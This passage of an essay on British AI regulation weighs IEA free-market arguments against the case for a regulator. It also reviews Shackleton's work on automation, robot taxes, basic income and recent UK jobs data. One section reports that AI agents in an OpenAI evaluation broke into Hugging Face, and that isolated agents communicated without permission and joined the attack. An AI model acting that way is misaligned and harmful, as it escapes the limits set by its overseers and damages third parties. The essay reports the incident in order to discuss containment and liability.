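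Another amendment followed on 19 October. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refuse. A developer could come within the law simply because a power company used its model. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment more mildly, as an effort to understand AI security incidents and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. The bill had not passed by the end of November.

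Pressure for a dedicated law also came from the House of Commons. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's defences, including no legal power to examine a model, no duty to report incidents and no power to halt a release. The committee's members come from three parties, including the Conservatives.

Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, wants an international agreement on AI before domestic legislation (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). On 30 November he proposed four "guardrails": humans should be able to step in when AI goes wrong, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should check their work, and AI should be kept out of the hands of bad actors (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He hopes the G20 will agree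 a "Manchester Compact" on these lines in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected both a frontier AI law and compulsory testing before release (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, 2026).

The IEA does not appear to have commented on Labour's promised bill or on Burnham's plans, so its authors' views on them are unclear.

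Littlewood was therefore wrong about the pace. Three years after his column, Britain has no statute on frontier AI, and two governments have declined to write one. His claim about the direction of policy has looked stronger since August 2026. But the new powers followed actual break-ins, and a government that responds to events is doing roughly what Lesh recommended. The best-known version of the ratchet allows for this. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs argued that governments take new powers in emergencies and give back only some of them afterwards. If Littlewood meant this kind of ratchet, he will be right if ministers keep some of the cyber bill's powers once the alarm has passed, and it is too early to know whether they will.

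### Can government wait for problems to arise?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent AI evaluator, reported in August that agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated without permission, and that large numbers of them had joined the attack.

This is difficult for Lesh's rule because agents can coordinate and attack in far less time than a minister needs to call a meeting, let alone draft a measure. But the break-in was also a case of learning from experience. Investigators established what had happened, and nothing about the episode suggests that the damage was beyond repair. One can fairly say that a specific problem arose and that governments should now deal with it.

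The incident is also a problem for people who rely on approval before release. The agents caused the damage during a test, so a rule that applies only when a product goes on sale would have come too late. The Commons committee recognised this and listed controls on training and internal use as a separate gap.

Waiting works much less well for models whose files anyone can download. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that these "open-weight" models are difficult to control once released. If one proves useful for making a biological weapon, its developer cannot recall the copies. This is the irreversible case in Joshua Gans's economic model.

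Lesh did not say whether a problem can count as having arisen before anyone is harmed, and much depends on the answer. Constantin reports that AISI found two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test within five hours. If a result like that counts as a problem, Lesh's rule allows a government to act before anyone is hurt, and he would disagree little with people who want models tested early. If someone has to be harmed first, the rule is safe only for harms that are small or that a court can put right.

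### The courts or a regulator

The best free-market answer is that the law can make developers careful without requiring them to get permission. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Breese that only the developers and deployers of AI agents can be responsible for an attack, because only they could have prevented it. A free-market advocate can agree and conclude that they should pay for the damage. Liability would give a company a reason to contain its agents during testing as well as after release, which approval at the point of sale would not.

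Criminal law is less helpful. The basic offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires that a person intends to access a computer and knows they have no permission. This covers a criminal who sends an agent to attack a hospital, but not a company whose agents break in without being asked, and an agent cannot be prosecuted. James Arnott, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, told Breese that agents apparently cannot be held liable for fraud either.

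Civil liability also weakens as the harm grows, because a company can lose no more than it owns. Suppose a company worth £500 billion could cause £2,000 billion of damage, and a precaution costing £10 billion would cut the chance of this by one percentage point. The precaution is worth £20 billion to society but only £5 billion to the company's shareholders, so they will not pay for it. And if an anonymous user does the damage with a downloaded model, there may be nobody to sue.

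Voluntary testing fills part of the gap. Sunak told Olson that companies such as OpenAI were "working really well" with the researchers in London who test their models. The Commons committee also values this work, but warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will get access to a model before release, or that anyone will act if AISI and the company disagree about its safety.

Ministers answer that compulsion could reduce Britain's access to AI. Reynolds fears that companies would withhold their best models, and Constantin adds that officials worry about AISI losing its early access to American tools. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, replies that Parliament can set terms for any AI sold in Britain. Figures that Smith cites against regulation suggest that the risk is real but modest. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI found that, relative to the United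 States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI law, so its 7% must have other causes. But Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so a company would give up less by leaving it.

Ritchie and colleagues propose a principles-based regulator for the development of the most advanced AI. Parliament might require, for example, that developers keep their systems under control during training and testing, and leave the regulator to judge whether each company's safeguards are good enough. The standard could then change as quickly as the technology, which answers much of Hewson's objection to fixed lists of risky uses. Most of the small firms Khurana and Lesh worried about would never deal with the regulator, because it would oversee only the most advanced work.

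Littlewood would see a drawback in this flexibility, since a regulator with broad principles can tighten its demands without going back to Parliament. Smith makes the same complaint about the discretion in the cyber bill. Parliament could limit this risk by letting the regulator's powers expire after a few years unless MPs vote to renew them, which would force ministers to show that the powers had been useful. Regulating companies abroad is a harder problem. OpenAI ran the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and a British regulator could have influenced that evaluation only by making containment a condition of doing business in Britain.

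## Jobs, productivity, robot taxes and basic income

The Institute of Economic Affairs' fullest text on AI is Len Shackleton's *Robocalypse Now?* (May 2018), which is about work. Shackleton, an economist at the University of Buckingham, argued that machines would not cause mass unemployment, and that a robot tax and a universal basic income (UBI) would be expensive responses to a problem Britain did not have. He wrote four and a half years before ChatGPT was released, so there is now some evidence on whether his predictions were right.

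### Why machines have not ended work so far

People have feared technological unemployment, a lasting loss of work to machines, for at least two centuries. The economist David Ricardo added a chapter on it to his main work in 1821. Shackleton lists later false alarms, including a commission that President Kennedy set up in the early 1960s and Jeremy Rifkin's 1995 bestseller *The End of Work*. He thinks the worriers overlook how an economy adjusts. When machines cut the cost of making a product, competition lowers its price, and the businesses where customers spend their savings hire more staff.

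Suppose companies pay £10 million a year for payroll services, of which £8 million goes to 200 clerks on £40,000 each. Software costing £2 million a year then replaces 150 of the clerks. The service now costs £6 million a year to provide, the price falls to match, and the companies have £4 million to spend on other things. If that £4 million and the £2 million for the software were all spent on wages, the money would fund 150 new jobs at the old salary.

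But the money may not become wages. The software company may spend its share on data centres, and customers may buy things that take little labour to make. The new jobs may also be in another city or need skills that a payroll clerk lacks. Shackleton accepts that such mismatches can keep unemployment up for "longish periods", but expects employment to recover eventually.

His main evidence is historical. In 1841 Britain had 97,000 blacksmiths and fewer than 3,000 railway workers. The blacksmiths' trade largely disappeared, yet the share of the population in work is at least as high as it was a century ago. Ryan Khurana had also used historical evidence the year before, in the IEA's *Artificial Intelligence, automation and the labour market (Part 2)*. He noted that Elizabeth I refused to patent a knitting machine in 1589 because she feared it would put people out of work, and argued that the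 least skilled gained most from Britain's later industrial growth.

Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, drew a more pessimistic lesson from the same period. He warned in April 2018 that automation could bring mass unemployment and stagnant wages, and that "Marx and Engels may again become relevant" (The Independent's *Mark Carney warns robots taking jobs could lead to rise of Marxism*). Philip Booth replied on the IEA's blog and in the Acton Institute's *Automation will not make Marx ‘relevant again’* (2018), complaining that Carney's analysis rested on many conditional statements and stirred up fear. Carney had a point, though, when he noted that labourers did not share fully in the gains of the first few decades of industrialisation, a delay that would last most of a working life.

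### 47% or 9%?

The most famous estimate in the debate came from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University in 2013. They asked machine learning experts which of 70 American occupations a machine could take over completely. They then identified features that correlated with the experts' answers, such as a need for manual dexterity, and used them to score 702 occupations. They concluded that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, "maybe" within a decade or two.

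Shackleton preferred a 2016 study by Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It put the share at 9% in the United States and 10% in Britain. They pointed out that people with the same job title do different things, and used a survey of individual workers' tasks to show that most jobs include some a machine could not handle. For example, Frey and Osborne gave economists, Shackleton's own profession, a 43% chance of automation, which may be fair for those who run forecasting models but less so for those who teach or advise clients.

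The OECD study improved on Frey and Osborne's account of how tasks are spread across jobs, but it started from their ratings and so kept their 2013 view of what machines could do. If machines learn to do more kinds of task, the OECD's 9% estimate will go out of date along with Frey and Osborne's 47%.

Shackleton also argued that employers often do not automate a job even when they could. Some of his reasons apply much better to robots than to AI that does skilled office work.

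| Barrier | Shackleton's example | Does it hold for office work? |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterity | A robot plumber in a cramped space | No, though it still protects plumbers |
| Judgement and social skill | Improvising with little data, or negotiating | Much less than in 2018 |
| Cost of supporting investment | Rebuilding motorways for driverless lorries | Less, because offices already have computers |
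| Regulation and public acceptance | Company accounts for which no person is responsible | Yes, especially in law, medicine and finance |
| Slow adoption | New technologies take years to reach their potential | Partly, because firms must still reorganise |

*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a Carnegie Endowment survey of the arguments, reports mixed evidence on AI's judgement. OpenAI tests its models on professional tasks that take people seven hours on average. In March 2026, expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work as good as or better than a professional's in 83% of cases. But on freelance projects that take a person several days, the best system that month matched the human standard only about 4% of the time. Models have improved since then.

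Khurana described part of the reason in 2017, in the IEA's *Artificial Intelligence, automation and the labour market (Part 1)*. People can do more than they can explain, and deep learning gets round this because the machine learns from data instead of commands. Work that depends on judgement is therefore less safe from automation than Shackleton supposed in 2018.

Shackleton's reassurance is also in some tension with his colleagues' aims. He counts regulation among the things that will slow automation, but they want less regulation of AI, which would give workers less time to adjust.

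### Millions of jobs come and go

Politicians watch the net change in employment, but Shackleton thinks the flows underneath matter more. He cites a government study of Britain's private sector between 1998 and 2008. In an average year, closing businesses shed 1.3 million jobs and shrinking ones another 1.2 million. New businesses created 920,000 jobs and growing ones 1.75 million. Britain therefore lost 2.5 million jobs a year and gained 2.67 million, a net increase of 170,000. (These are jobs, not people, and many disappeared when somebody retired or moved on.)

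An economy that replaces 2.5 million jobs a year can absorb a good deal of disruption. But the net gain is small compared with the number of jobs created and lost. If losses had been 7% higher, or creation slightly less than 7% lower, employment would not have grown. Ordinary turnover is also easier on workers than the decline of an occupation. A barista whose café closes can take a similar job at a new one nearby, but an insurance underwriter whose trade is shrinking has to start again in another.

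### Taxing robots

Bill Gates had suggested a robot tax to replace lost income tax and pay for retraining, and Jeremy Corbyn, then the Labour leader, was interested. Shackleton doubted that anyone could define a robot. One expert's definition, roughly a programmable machine that carries out tasks by itself, might cover an aircraft's autopilot or a smart heating system. Even supporters of the tax would want exceptions for robots that help surgeons or defuse bombs. He also thought Britain had too few robots. It had 71 per 10,000 manufacturing workers, against an average of 74 across 44 countries, and was the only G7 country below the average.

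Shackleton added that, in the near future, robots were likely to replace jobs only in manufacturing, extraction, transport and energy, which together employed around 15% of British workers. The IEA's press release, *Robot tax would damage UK investment* (2018), claimed that even a successful tax could "protect just 15 per cent of UK workers' jobs". But the 15% included everyone in those industries, and robots threatened only some of their jobs. The release also left out "in the near future", which made a short-term forecast look like a lasting limit.

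AI has made the 15% figure out of date as a measure of who is exposed to automation. *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*, a study for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) by Bellon, Deb and colleagues (2026), puts nearly two-thirds of British workers in occupations exposed to AI. More than half of those workers are in jobs where AI is more likely to assist than replace them, which leaves somewhat under a third of the workforce in jobs more vulnerable to replacement. But AI also strengthens Shackleton's objection to a robot tax, because a tax on mechanical arms would miss the software that drafts contracts, and a tax on software would need a rule to separate an AI system from a spreadsheet.

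The better argument for a robot tax is that the present system favours machines. An employer pays National Insurance on a clerk's wages but not on a software subscription. Shackleton agrees that taxes on employment discourage hiring, but would rather cut them than add a tax on machines. Rishi Sunak has since moved in the same direction, according to City AM's *Sunak urges rethink on taxing jobs as AI begins to reshape hiring*. Shackleton would pay for the cuts by reducing public spending and taxing environmental damage or land values. A land tax would still raise money if far fewer people worked.

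### What a basic income would cost

A universal basic income (UBI) is an unconditional regular payment from the state to every citizen. Shackleton calculated that if Britain scrapped its existing benefits, including the state pension, the roughly £250 billion it spent on them in 2018 would give everyone just under £4,000 a year. The new state pension alone was £8,296, and 2.5 million ill or disabled people received about £18,000 each in total support. Protecting the main groups from large losses would cost perhaps another £100 billion. Paying everyone £10,000, which he says the former Labour leader Ed Miliband had suggested, would cost about £580 billion, and some people with severe disabilities would still need more.

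These estimates are rough. The lower payment implies at least 62.5 million recipients and the higher one 58 million, so Shackleton must have counted people differently, perhaps by giving children less. More importantly, £580 billion is the gross cost. Someone who receives £10,000 and pays £10,000 more in tax is no worse off, so the net transfer would be much smaller. But the higher tax rates would still make an extra hour of work less worthwhile.

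Shackleton accepts that basic income pilots and a study of lottery winners found only small effects on how much people work, but notes that no country has tried a large, permanent payment for everyone. He also worries that political parties would compete to raise the payment, or that governments would attach conditions to it and use it to control how people live.

He proposes conventional remedies, such as making labour cheaper through lower employment taxes, lighter regulation and changes to the minimum wage, since a minimum wage may encourage employers to automate low-skilled work. He would also make it easier to start a business or enter a licensed occupation. In the institute's magazine, Khurana (2018) proposed a more liberal education system that could respond faster to changing demand for skills.

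### British jobs in 2025 and 2026

Unemployment was below 4.5% when Shackleton wrote. By December 2025 it had reached 5.1%, and 13.4% among people aged 18 to 24, which he called "worryingly high" in a statement reposted as PharmiWeb's *Government’s 'cack-handed' policy choices hits jobs* (2025). In the IEA newsletter *Labour Market Malaise* (2025), published that October, he had blamed rising unemployment on a higher minimum wage, an increase in employers' National Insurance and the government's Employment Rights Bill, and did not mention AI.

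The institute discussed AI and jobs in the spring of 2026. In *Job(s) news!*, another IEA newsletter, Price cited research by the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, that found no sign of AI replacing jobs at scale. He concluded that government policy was the bigger immediate threat. His colleague Daniel Freeman argued on the institute's podcast that earlier technologies took decades to change the economy.

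Most of the British evidence supports them so far. Bank Underground's *Generative AI* (2026), a Bank of England staff blog post, cites an official survey in which 23% of firms used AI and only 4% of those, or fewer than one firm in a hundred overall, had cut staff because of it. Serôdio, in *Are we worrying about the wrong workers?*, reports that employment in the British occupations most exposed to generative AI has grown by 5% to 10% since ChatGPT appeared. Vacancies in exposed jobs were falling before ChatGPT and have risen since the summer of 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Wrongly Blamed for Britain’s Job Losses, Analysis Suggests* (2026).

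The evidence on young workers is less reassuring. Tawil cites a Stanford study that found a 16% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while older workers were unaffected. Deloitte notes that some British studies have also found weaker employment among the young in such jobs. Shackleton's explanation fits shops and bars, where he saw the heaviest losses and where AI does little of the work, but British tax rises cannot explain why young American programmers are struggling. Both AI and tax rises may be reducing youth employment in Britain.

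A survey by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a left-leaning think tank, is harder to reconcile with the official figures. Eastern Eye reports that 4% of the British workers surveyed said they had lost a job because of AI, which would be more than a million people nationally. Dismissed workers may not know why they were let go, and employers may not want to admit the reason. National statistics cannot easily settle the matter, because the economy loses some 2.5 million jobs a year and a few hundred thousand losses to AI would be hard to detect among them.

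Company bosses expect more change than they have seen. Curtice (2026), in *Jobs-pocalypse or productivi-splosion?*, summarises a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in several countries, which a colleague at the Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, helped to run. About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. Over the next three, they expected productivity to rise by 1.4% and employment to fall by 0.7%, mainly because they would hire fewer people. Firms would therefore turn about half of the gain into extra output and half into a smaller workforce. A 0.7% fall across Britain's 34 million workers would be about 240,000 jobs. However, the executives were predicting only for their own firms, and Shackleton's argument relies heavily on jobs that other firms create.

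### What Britain could gain

Bellon and colleagues at the IMF estimate what AI could add to Britain's output. In their model, a firm adopts AI for a task when the saving on wages is worth the cost. They then test two policies. One halves the uncertainty about where firms may lawfully use AI, and the other trains or admits enough specialists to halve the extra pay for AI skills.

| Effect on output | After 5 years | After 10 years |
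|---|---|---|
| AI with neither policy | +3.3% | +8.0% |
| Added by clearer regulation | 1.2 points | 1.7 points |
| Added by more AI skills | 0.8 points | 1.6 points |

Bellon and colleagues say the two policies together would raise the gain by two-thirds. That is about right after five years, but simply adding the effects gives an increase closer to 41% after ten years.

The IMF economists' analysis gives some support to the IEA's case. The economists think Britain has avoided the compliance costs of the EU AI Act, and they treat regulation as slowing adoption. They also cite an estimate that restructuring costs a British firm 19 months' salary per employee, against about seven in the United States and under three in Denmark, which supports Shackleton's case for a more flexible labour market. But Denmark combines easy dismissal with generous unemployment benefits, a combination Shackleton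 does not propose.

The modelled policy also clarifies the law more than it deregulates. Bellon and colleagues want the government to settle questions about copyright and liability, but they leave half of the regulatory constraint in place because it reflects real needs, such as having a qualified person answer for a medical decision. British businesses often mention regulation in surveys, but it is never the main obstacle to AI that they report.

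The model is least informative about how workers would fare. It leaves out the disruption of moving people between jobs, and Bellon and colleagues say that related work suggests many workers could see lower wages even as pay rises overall. They also assume that AI will eventually raise the share of national income that goes to owners of capital by about ten percentage points. If workers' share fell from 60% to 50%, output would have to rise by 20% to keep their total income unchanged. The payroll example is weak on this point because the money freed by cheaper production may not reach workers.

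### If AI takes the new jobs too

In *A World Without Work*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, the economist Daniel Susskind (2026) argued that people who worried about automation in the past were wrong because they noticed machines replacing people at some tasks but missed how the same machines raised demand for people at others. Progress strengthens the first effect, and he thinks it may now weaken the second. If software takes over payroll and customers spend the money they save elsewhere, the businesses they spend it at can also choose AI over people. Work would then decline gradually rather than suddenly.

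Shackleton's own examples show how this could happen. He listed IT professionals, web designers and social media managers among the new jobs that technology had created, and AI can now do a good part of their work. He also listed care workers, hairdressers and tattooists, whose jobs look as safe as they did in 2018. According to the research Price cites, employment of programmers in Britain has so far risen, so AI may still be creating more work for them than it takes away.

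Optimists reply that richer people will spend more on things they want from other people, such as care, teaching, live performance and craft. Tawil adds that demand for health care and education may grow a lot as they become cheaper. This is plausible even if machines can do the same work better. But it is uncertain whether such jobs could employ a third of the workforce at decent pay, or whether a laid-off financial analyst would want to become a carer.

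Low pay may be a greater danger than a shortage of jobs. If an AI system can do a bookkeeper's work just as well for £2 an hour, no employer will pay a person much more than that to do it. If the same becomes true of most occupations, wages will fall across the economy. Shackleton's remedies help when a worker costs slightly more than the machine, because a tax cut can close a small gap. If the gap were £10 an hour, abolishing every tax on employment would not close it, and abolishing the minimum wage would create jobs that nobody could live on. People would then need income from shares in the companies that profit or from the state, and Shackleton's objections to a basic income would have to be weighed against the lack of a better alternative.
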